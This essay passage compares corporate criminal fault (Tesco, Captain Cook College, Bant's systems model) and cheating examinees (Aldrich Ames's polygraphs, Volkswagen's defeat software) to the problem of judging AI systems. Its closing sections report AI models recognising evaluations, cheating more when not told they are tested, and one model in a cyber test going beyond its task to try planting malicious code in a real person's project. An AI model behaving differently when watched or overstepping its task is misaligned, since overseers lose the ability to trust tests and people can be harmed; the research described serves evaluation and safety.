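The right rule depends partly on who or what holds the licence. *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) reports that under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, the developer would get a licence for the base model. But one company may build the base model, a second may train it further for clinics, and a third may connect it to other software. Any of them could change how the system treats patients. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where a system is used, which favours licensing each system in its own setting. A regulator would then have to review the system again when the clinic changed its software, even if the base model stayed the same.

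The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that wants faster adoption, would license the company instead of the AI system. A company could start with a two-year provisional licence, and would have to carry malpractice insurance and appoint a medical director. It would also have to name an official to certify its reports and receive legal papers, though under the bill this role alone would not make the official a practitioner. The licence would remain valid however often the system was updated, and an injured patient would know whom to sue. But the regulator would be judging whether the company can be trusted to look after its system, rather than judging the system itself.

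## Corporations: fault without a single mind

Courts have convicted companies of crimes for well over a century, although a company has no mind of its own. It cannot panic at the wheel, as Jim Smith said he did, or honestly mistake bomb casings for abandoned scrap. Judges and juries still find that companies knew or intended something, or acted dishonestly, so they might be able to make similar findings about an AI system without first settling whether it has a mind.

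Whether corporate law is a useful precedent for AI systems depends on how it finds fault in a company. Most corporate law uses *attribution*, which means counting one party's acts or knowledge as another's. A company knows something because one of its employees knows it. An AI system has no employees whose knowledge could count as its own, so a method that always leads back to a person would be a poor precedent. In 2024, several judges of Australia's highest court supported a different method, which finds a company's state of mind in the way it runs its business.

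### Whose mind is the company's?

Larkfield, an invented company, sells gas heaters through 300 shops. One model can leak carbon monoxide, and head office has told the shops to stop selling it. Owen, a salesman, finds one in his stockroom. He knows it can leak, but he tells a customer it is perfectly safe so that the sale will bring his shop up to its monthly target. Owen has committed fraud, but whether Larkfield has too depends on the country.

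In American federal courts, a corporation is guilty of any crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the corporation's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, when it upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The justices reasoned that so much business now went through corporations that Congress could not control it if corporations were immune from prosecution.

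Head office's instruction would not protect Larkfield from conviction. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for its part in a boycott of suppliers in Portland, Oregon, although managers there testified that they had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. The agent admitted that he had threatened a supplier anyway, out of personal pique. Under this rule, a company with 50,000 employees can be convicted because one of them disobeyed instructions. American prosecutors soften the rule by choosing which companies to charge, partly according to how seriously each one tried to prevent crime.

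English courts would traditionally have acquitted Larkfield. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop in Cheshire had advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, the shop manager failed to notice, and a customer was charged full price. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager, one of hundreds at Tesco, was another person, because a company's *directing mind* includes only the people who control it, such as its directors and anyone to whom they have delegated their powers.

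This rule keeps companies from being liable for every dishonest salesman, but it favours large companies. If Owen ran his own shop through a one-man company, that company would be guilty. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed because nobody senior enough to count as the company was personally guilty. In 2018 a judge held that even the chief executive and finance director of Barclays did not count as the bank in a disputed fundraising, because the board had kept the final say.

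Parliament has since widened the rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of fraud or another economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority. Senior managers include anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. Owen is still too junior to count, but Larkfield would be guilty if its northern sales director told a hundred shops to call the heater safe. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to all crimes.

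The same Act created an offence that does not require courts to decide whose mind counts as the company's. Since September 2025, a large company commits a crime if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors must prove Owen's fraud but don't have to prove anything about the directors. Larkfield would then have to show, for example, that it had trained its staff and collected the withdrawn heaters. This is close to a negligence test with the burden of proof reversed. Parliament had already created a similar offence for bribery, and in 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, of failing to prevent bribery. The firm had reported the bribes itself and argued that a business of its size needed no elaborate policy.

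All these rules need at least one guilty person. Suppose instead that Owen believes the heater is safe. An engineer at head office knows that heaters leak if their serial numbers begin with 7, but thinks all of those heaters are still in the warehouse. A stock clerk knows they have gone to the shops but has never heard of a leak.

| What happened | American employer rule | *Tesco* | Senior-manager rule | Failure to prevent fraud |
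|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen lies | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty unless procedures were reasonable |
| The northern sales director orders shops to lie | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless procedures were reasonable |
| The board orders shops to lie | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Nobody lies, but the engineer and the clerk each know half the truth | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

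### Adding up what employees know

American prosecutors have tried to prove cases like that of the engineer and the clerk by adding together what different employees knew. The leading example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On thirty-one occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that from a Boston branch by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports.

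The bank's failure to report was a serious crime only if it was wilful, so the jury had to decide what the bank knew. The trial judge told the jurors to add up everything that its employees knew as part of their jobs. Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted, and the judge fined the bank $1.24 million. The appeals court approved the instruction because large companies divide knowledge among departments, and a bank should not avoid conviction by arguing that no single employee knew everything.

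Lawyers have argued ever since about how much the case decided. The judge treated wilfulness separately and allowed the jury to find it in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. There was also evidence that some staff who dealt with McDonough realised his withdrawals were reportable, so the jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly made false claims for public money. The court objected that this would punish a company even when nobody in it knew the claims were false.

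A court might convict Larkfield of knowingly supplying an unsafe heater by pooling what its engineer and clerk each knew. It could not convict Larkfield of fraud this way, because fraud requires dishonesty, and combining what two honest people know does not make anyone dishonest. Even the finding of knowledge would be artificial, because what the engineer and the clerk know cannot help a customer unless somebody puts it together. Whether Larkfield should have made sure that somebody did is a question about how it organised its business.

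### Captain Cook College

Australian judges considered that question in a case about student loans. In 2015 the government paid for many vocational courses by sending the fees straight to the college. After a cut-off called the census date, the student owed the government the fees plus 20 percent. Productivity Partners, which traded as Captain Cook College, sold online diplomas under this scheme and paid agents a commission for each recruit. Some agents enrolled people who did not understand they were taking on a debt, lacked the literacy for the course or had no suitable computer.

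The college had two safeguards. About 48 hours after an application arrived, its staff phoned the applicant to check that she understood the debt and could manage the course. Before the census date, they also withdrew students whom they could not reach or who had done no work. Stewart (2025) reports in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* that the agents disliked the checks and began sending recruits to other colleges, so enrolments fell. From 7 September 2015 the college stopped phoning applicants itself and let the agents make the calls. It also stopped withdrawing inactive students.

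The new process ran until 18 December. It left about 5,500 people owing more than 60 million Australian dollars, and about 86 percent of them never logged in to their course, according to *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties*, published by the ACCC, the consumer regulator. More than 90 percent completed no part of their course, according to the ACCC's *High Court dismisses Captain Cook College's appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding*.

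Australian consumer law forbids *unconscionable* conduct in trade, which is roughly conduct so far below accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. Stewart, the trial judge, held in 2021 that the college had broken this law, and the High Court of Australia dismissed the last appeals in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Stewart repeatedly used mental language in his formal declaration, stating that the college *knew* its agents were likely to behave unethically, *knew* that dropping the checks would make this worse, and dropped them *with the purpose* of increasing enrolments and revenue.

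The case also shows how this differs from the American employer rule. The regulator had complained separately about five students. An appeal court cleared the college of unconscionable conduct towards four of them because the college withdrew them and cancelled their debts once it learned how recruiters had treated them. The college was held responsible for the process that allowed such treatment, but not for everything its recruiters did.

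### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Two High Court judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, explained how a college can have knowledge. Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, drawing on the work of Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong counts two more of the seven judges as supporters of Gordon's reasoning, while Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, more cautiously calls their support arguable. Cheong also argues that English courts have been moving the same way in cases about parent companies.

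Bant's model, Systems Intentionality, starts from a company's daily practice, which may differ a good deal from its written policies. Companies set up systems for a purpose, so running one is deliberate conduct. A court can then infer which results the company intended from the system's features, including the steps it leaves out and how the company reacts when things go wrong. Bant also assumes that a company knows the features its system needs to work, since otherwise the system would work only by chance. A company that pleads accident or mistake has to prove it.

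Her illustration is a cook following a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs or the helper who folds in the flour secretly hopes that this will ruin everything. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, it may be a mistake the first time. But if it keeps happening and the cook changes nothing, then the cook means to make pancakes.

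Suppose Larkfield used to send the shops an automatic warning whenever engineers found a fault, but switched it off because it held up sales. Customers wrote in about headaches for a year, and nothing changed. Under Bant's model, a court could find that Larkfield knew it was selling dangerous heaters, even though Owen, the engineer and the clerk each knew too little to be guilty of anything.

The idea has spread since the ruling. *Asking why* (High Court of Australia, 2026), a speech by Gordon, lists later Australian cases in which courts have considered it, including Epic Games's suit against Apple. Bant has also applied the model to government bodies, which increasingly automate their work.

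### Conduct alone, or borrowed minds?

If Bant is right, the model looks like the precedent needed for AI, because it lets courts find knowledge and purpose without looking for a person who had them. The private thoughts of the helper in the kitchen are irrelevant. Bant says that courts *infer* a human being's state of mind from conduct but *construct* a company's by interpreting its conduct objectively. There is no hidden fact about the company's mind behind the construction, whereas what Smith foresaw in those ten seconds was a fact the jury could get wrong.

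The two judges disagreed, or at least differed in emphasis, about whether senior people must authorise a company's system. Edelman described systems built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", while Gordon accepted that a system may develop as a practice without formal approval. Bant worries that requiring senior authority would make fault depend on individual minds again, and would let executives protect a company by staying ignorant of what its staff had been doing for years.

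In *Productivity Partners*, the judges did not have to choose between the old and new methods, because individual executives were also at fault. Ian Cook, the college's chief executive, had admitted being knowingly involved. Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of its parent company, Site Group, helped to oversee the change and later became the college's acting chief executive. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), Wills knew the essential facts and took part, and Site was liable because his knowledge counted as its own. This older method of attribution might well have worked against the college too, so nobody yet knows how the new method would fare where no individual understood what was happening.

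Judging a corporation also relies, less obviously, on familiarity with human minds. Stewart could see why the college dropped its checks because everyone knows why people run businesses and what they do when revenue falls. Jurors drew on the same familiarity when they judged Smith. A process that people design, staff and complain about is likely to serve purposes that other people recognise. If it keeps producing a terrible result, somebody has probably noticed and accepted it, which is why it seems fair to make the company prove otherwise. It would be less fair to require this of an individual defendant, and an American judge who told jurors to presume intent in a criminal trial would probably repeat the error in *Sandstrom*.

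The college's case comes closer to a verdict on a disposition than most court judgments. Anyone who understood the college's new process could predict how it would treat the next thousand applicants, whereas a finding that a salesman lied on Tuesday is little help in predicting what he will do on Wednesday. The judges could understand the process because it consisted of instructions, phone calls and omissions that witnesses could describe. Nobody can yet work out how a language model will behave from its billions of numerical settings. Companies can also hide how their systems work, as Volkswagen did.

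A court can examine the system that a company builds around its AI. Bant denies that code makes autonomous decisions, and says that a program's default settings and limits reveal the choices of the company that uses it. University of Melbourne's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* says that the ruling also covers wrongdoing through AI. Bant's argument fits a program that automatically renews subscriptions better than it fits a chatbot, whose developers did not choose most of what it will say. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot tells a customer that the leaking heater is safe, though nobody told it to. On Bant's reasoning, that could be a genuine mistake, but if Larkfield had received fifty complaints and corrected nothing, it would be part of how the company sells heaters.

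### Can a company deserve blame?

A court can fine a company to deter others without believing the company deserves it, just as negligence law can make a man pay for a fire he lacked the intelligence to foresee. Some philosophers think companies can also deserve blame. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company has an internal decision structure, with a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. On his account, when directors vote according to those rules, their separate acts become one act of the company, done for the company's reasons.

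Christian List and Philip Pettit made this idea more precise. Suppose Larkfield's policy is to keep selling a faulty heater only if three conditions are met, and its three directors vote on each condition.

| Director | The leak is rare | Household alarms will catch it | Withdrawal would ruin the company | Director's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | No | Stop selling |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Stop selling |
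| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | Stop selling |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each statement passes by two votes to one, so under the policy Larkfield keeps selling, although every director thinks it should stop. The company's view depends entirely on the directors' views, but none of them holds it. Three people in one room would surely notice this and vote again, and they would be to blame if they didn't. But in a large company, the three questions might go to three departments that never meet.

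List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that blaming individuals can leave a gap. Pettit's example is the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where the blame that individuals bore seemed too little for 193 deaths. Holding the company itself responsible would fill the gap, provided that a company can bear responsibility. People don't blame a hurricane just because there is no one else to blame. List's three conditions for responsibility are that the entity can make moral judgments and act on them, has the information it needs, and has control over what it does.

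He thinks that some companies meet these conditions and that AI systems could too. He describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or someone else takes it on in full. As a backup, he suggests strict liability for the owner or operator.

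Following Pettit, List judges moral agency by whether outsiders can challenge an entity with moral reasons and get a reasoned answer, as they might from a company's ethics committee. He wrote before ChatGPT and did not claim that any machine could do this. Chatbots now discuss the ethics of their own conduct at length. But as Machidon and colleagues warned, a model's stated reasons are not evidence of what produced its answer, so such discussion is now only weak evidence of moral agency.

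### The objection from membership

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between companies and AI systems because companies consist of responsible agents and act only through them, while AI systems do neither. Most reasons for and against blaming companies depend on the people in them. Pettit, for instance, argues that punishing a company encourages its shareholders to watch its managers more closely. Critics answer that the punishment also hurts innocent employees. Neither point applies to an AI system, which has no shareholders or employees inside it.

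Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that companies deserve blame. If the employees who carried out a bad act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what they made it do. They compare the company to a person whose brain is controlled by an evil neuroscientist. If no employee is to blame, the fact that the company wanted the bad result is not enough to make it blameworthy. They imagine a Mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, his toddler mistakes a real gun for a toy and shoots the rival. The boss wanted the man dead, but he did not murder him.

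Bant's model partly answers this. Captain Cook College removed the checks that had kept unsuitable people out, and its ordinary procedures then earned revenue from their enrolments, so it did more than hope they would enrol while somebody else happened to enrol them. The comparison with the neuroscientist also seems too strong, since companies shape their employees, through training, bonuses and the threat of dismissal, at least as much as employees shape companies.

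The point about membership is harder to answer. Bhargava and Velasquez describe a programmer who builds racist rules into software that approves mortgages and later abandons his racism. The software still applies those rules. If everyone in a racist company abandoned their racism, they would start getting rid of its racist policies. A company can be slower to reform than this suggests, but its members can feel ashamed, talk to journalists or refuse an order. Larkfield's clerk might mention the missing heaters to the engineer at lunch. Outsiders rely on these possibilities whenever they trust a company, usually without thinking about it, but an AI system has no members who could reconsider what it does.

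List acknowledges that people make up a company, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. He replies that moral agency might work through a different mechanism in a machine. If so, somebody would have to show that a particular machine had such a mechanism. The corporate precedent would not help, because nobody ever had to show that the people in companies had one. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that the example of companies cannot settle whether AI systems can ever deserve blame.

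### Liability without blame

Both sides allow for a more modest position. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that companies are a precedent for giving non-human entities legal personhood, and List notes a reviewer's suggestion that the law could make a deployer pay for an AI system's unreasonable acts even if the system is not a moral agent. The law already does roughly this when it makes an employer pay for an injury that an employee causes at work.

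Liability still requires someone to pay. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, points out that directors control their company and have agreed to take on legal responsibilities for it. But when an AI system keeps learning after it is sold, its programmers may have lost contact with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice how it has changed. Strict liability might therefore fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The comment concludes that the most plausible approach is to treat the system's acts as those of a company that has accepted responsibility, which is existing corporate liability. For medical AI, it suggests a no-fault insurance scheme that would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

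Captain Cook College shows how much even corporate liability depends on people. The precedent argument requires *accountability*, an arrangement by which someone must explain the conduct, repair the harm and bear a sanction. In May 2025 Stewart ordered the college to pay $20.75 million and its parent $10 million. But both companies had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, less than a month before the penalty hearing, and the regulator cannot enforce the orders against them without the court's permission. The government had already waived the students' debts, at a cost to taxpayers. Wills and Cook could not escape their own penalties by putting a company into administration. Stewart fined Wills $400,000 and banned him from managing companies for three years, and Cook had earlier received a $250,000 penalty and a three-year ban.

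If courts carry over only legal liability, much of the corporate precedent still applies. Without a theory of machine minds, they can hold a company accountable for what its AI systems do, either by attribution or by examining how it tests, supervises and corrects them. But they would be judging the company rather than the AI system, so Larkfield would be liable for its chatbot's fifty false assurances whether the chatbot had learned to say anything that closes a sale or had faithfully repeated an out-of-date safety sheet.

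## When the subject deceives the examiner: spies and Volkswagen

Few of the examinations described so far have to deal with cheats. Medical students usually pass by learning medicine. Licensing checked doctors for incompetence, so it gave Harold Shipman, who murdered his patients, little trouble. Intelligence agencies, however, screen their staff for people who are hiding something, and the United States has long banned software that makes a car run cleaner in an emissions test than on the road. Both the agencies and the car regulators still passed cheats and took years to catch them. An AI system that can recognise a test would put its examiners in a similar position.

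### How Aldrich Ames passed

Aldrich Ames's job at the CIA was to check whether its Soviet sources were genuine. In April 1985, worried about money after his marriage broke down, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. In June he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important sources. The Soviet authorities began arresting them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames went on spying for almost nine years, and ten of the agents the CIA lost were executed.

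During that time Ames passed two polygraph tests. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs during questioning, and the examiner infers from changes in them whether the person is lying. In May 1986 Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. He said that he worked on Soviet matters, that a defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that he feared they would approach him in Rome, where he was about to start a new job. The examiner repeated the questions and decided he was truthful. When the FBI reread the charts seven years later, it thought nobody had properly explained the reaction. It also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets.

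By his second test, in April 1991, a colleague had already reported that Ames seemed too rich. This time he reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped after several hours and called him back four days later, when a different examiner passed him. The first examiner wrote that he didn't think Ames was a spy but was not "100% convinced because of the money situation". In a recent background check, a co-worker had said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames was a spy, but nobody gave the first examiner the results before the test. Ames said the KGB, the Soviet security service, had never trained him to beat the polygraph and had only told him to relax.

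Several polygraph examiners later blamed their colleagues for being too friendly, since a person who doesn't fear detection may not react. If so, the result depends on the subject's mood as well as on whether he is lying.

Passing the second polygraph also made Ames look less suspicious to investigators. A CIA officer in Bogotá then reported, on thin evidence, that the family of Ames's Colombian wife was well off. In the autumn of 1991, the investigators put their inquiry into him on hold.

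### How investigators caught him

Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames took home $336,164 in salary and spent at least $1,397,300. He paid cash for a $540,000 house. In November 1989, a CIA employee who knew that Ames's wife's family was not rich reported him, but the agency had only one investigator on the case. The investigator left for a two-month training course, and when he came back his superiors assigned him to other leads.

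In 1992 a joint team from the CIA and the FBI finally obtained Ames's bank and credit card records. The investigators compared the dates of his deposits to the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, and found that many of the deposits followed the lunches. Ames had reported some of the lunches himself, because officially he was assessing the diplomat as a possible source. The FBI then tapped his phone and searched his rubbish, his house and his computer, where it found his messages to the KGB. It arrested him in February 1994. He pleaded guilty and went to prison for life.

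Ames's spending alone would have proved very little. In 1988 the CIA had investigated another employee with access to some of the lost cases, who also spent far more than his salary and had trouble with polygraph tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that after a year investigators learned the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The agency took away that employee's access to sensitive operations anyway. The dates of Ames's deposits were much stronger evidence than the totals, because an inheritance would not explain why the deposits repeatedly followed his lunches with a Soviet diplomat.

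### Ten spies among ten thousand

Ames was only one case, and even a good test sometimes fails. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines what would happen if an employer tested everyone. The council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed 57 studies. It found that when examiners ask about one specific incident, and the people tested are untrained in beating the test, the polygraph distinguishes lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. The polygraph is almost certainly less accurate in general screening, where the questions are vaguer.

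The council's example assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports. At that level, a randomly chosen liar would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person about nine times out of ten. An index of 0.5 would be no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. The examiners must decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. They can set the threshold low, so that most spies fail, or high, so that few loyal employees do.

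| | Set to catch most spies | Set to flag few loyal people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 (16%) | 39 of 9,990 (0.4%) |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 2 ÷ 8,394 = 0.02% | 8 ÷ 9,959 = 0.08% |

With the first setting, investigators would have to examine about 200 people for every spy they found, because loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1 and even a modest error rate among them produces far more false positives than there are spies. The second setting classifies 9,953 of the 10,000 people correctly, or 99.5 percent, but passing everybody without a test would classify 9,990 correctly.

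The last row matters most for somebody like Ames. Before any test, a given employee has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy. Passing the second version lowers that only to 0.08 percent, so a pass should hardly change anyone's mind.

The council concluded that agencies should treat a failed screening test, at most, as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that spies have good reason to learn to control their reactions, and that too much faith in the polygraph may lead agencies to relax their other precautions. The test can still be useful as a deterrent. Ames said he might never have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. The test also prompts confessions, though these can lead to further harm. After Edward Lee Howard made damaging admissions during a polygraph in 1983, the CIA dismissed him, and he took revenge by betraying its operations to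 the KGB.

The polygraph produces so many false alarms because it records nervousness, which honest people feel too. An emissions test measures the exhaust itself, so a car that fails is almost certainly dirty, though one that passes may still be dirty on the road.

### The car that knew the test

In the United States a new diesel car could emit no more than 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice (2017), Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had realised they could not build a diesel that would both meet the American limits and sell, so they used software to cheat.

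Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, at speeds that followed a published pattern. Volkswagen's software monitored signals including the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the car used its full pollution controls. Otherwise the software turned them down, which reduced wear on expensive parts. When some of those parts wore out early anyway, the engineers suspected that the software in some cars was wrongly detecting a test on the road and leaving the full controls on, so they refined it.

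The regulators who certified these cars measured them accurately and were right that they met the emissions limit on the rollers. Their mistake was to assume that this result showed how the cars would behave when their owners drove them.

The people who exposed this had expected to find clean cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesels sold under the stricter American rules performed well on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars, drove them around California, and took one to Seattle and back. Gregory Thompson and colleagues published the results in May 2014.

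| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads |

At worst, the Jetta emitted about 2.5 grams per mile, against a limit of 0.07. Both Volkswagens then met the limit in a California laboratory. That ruled out a simple fault in the cars' pollution controls, which would have shown up there too. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the road or the equipment.

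### From a strange result to a guilty plea

The measurements showed that something was wrong, but not that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess emissions.

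In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told California officials that the cars behaved differently on rollers. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the federal agency made it public two weeks later. Volkswagen then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Prosecutors wanted to know who was responsible. About forty employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had deleted thousands of documents, but investigators recovered many of them. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to cooperate. He still went to prison for 40 months, and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, received seven years. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars with false statements. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in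 civil penalties, and had to accept an independent monitor for three years. An earlier civil settlement, worth up to $14.7 billion, went mainly towards buying back or fixing cars and compensating their owners. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

Regulators also changed the examination. A week after the scandal broke, the Environmental Protection Agency told all manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably meet in ordinary use. The European Union had begun to prepare a road test before the scandal, and from September 2017 new models had to pass it. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with measuring equipment attached. At first the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on these drives, partly because conditions vary from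 one drive to the next.

Ames and Volkswagen were both caught by much the same kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Ames | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement in ordinary use | Spending and bank deposits | Exhaust on public roads |
| Documents | Bank and credit card records, then his computer files | Company emails and recovered files |
| Witnesses | A colleague who knew that his wife's family was not rich | An employee who disobeyed orders, and engineers who cooperated |

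In both cases, people became suspicious because of what they saw in ordinary life. Documents and witnesses then ruled out innocent explanations, such as a rich wife or a technical fault.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Researchers who study evaluation awareness in AI models measure both whether a model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently. A driver who spots every speed camera may still keep to the limit everywhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Volkswagen's cars lacked this invariance, because they recognised the emissions test and behaved differently during it.

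The evidence that models recognise tests is strong. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on the same index as the polygraph in the council's example.

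Besides asking a model whether it suspects a test, researchers can look for signs of suspicion inside it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of the records from its main behavioural tests. The figure was higher in the cases testers care about most, where the model could resist being shut down or was working with great autonomy. In its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized".

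The latest official figure is much higher. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This does not show a rise from 29 percent, because the two organisations used different tests and counted different things. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

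A model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked.

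### How much does it change what they do?

The evidence here is thinner. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had affected a real choice. cheema reports that the company found them in 43 percent of the records from an automated audit, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three slightly older models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The cases might include a model that mentions its suspicions and then does the right thing, as well as one that refuses a harmful request only because it suspects a test.

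A simple experiment can measure whether a model behaves better or worse when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task on which they were tempted to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 percent to 53 percent.

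That looks a lot like Volkswagen. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative. The line may also have signaled that whoever set the task would object to shortcuts. A further test could add a line that discourages shortcuts without mentioning any measurement. If cheating fell just as far, the model might simply have misunderstood the task.

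Researchers can also interfere with a model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, describes an experiment that weakened Claude Mythos Preview's internal representation of being in a test. The model then cooperated more with attempts to misuse it, so at least some of its good behaviour in tests seems to have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

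### When a model mistakes the world for a test

When a Volkswagen's software misclassified road driving as a laboratory test, the car ran cleaner. An AI model that mistakes real use for a test may instead behave worse, because it acts on the assumption that nobody real can get hurt.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond its task and affected real people. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

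*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident in a simulation to examine the excuse that the model thought it was all a simulation. Mythos 5 often did reason that the people it was targeting were not real, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation. This seems right to me as a rule for testers, partly because a model that talks itself into believing that real people are fake can do so again after release.

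The rule has a drawback, since some models that misbehave in an obvious game would behave well when the situation is real. But missing a dangerous model is usually the worse mistake.

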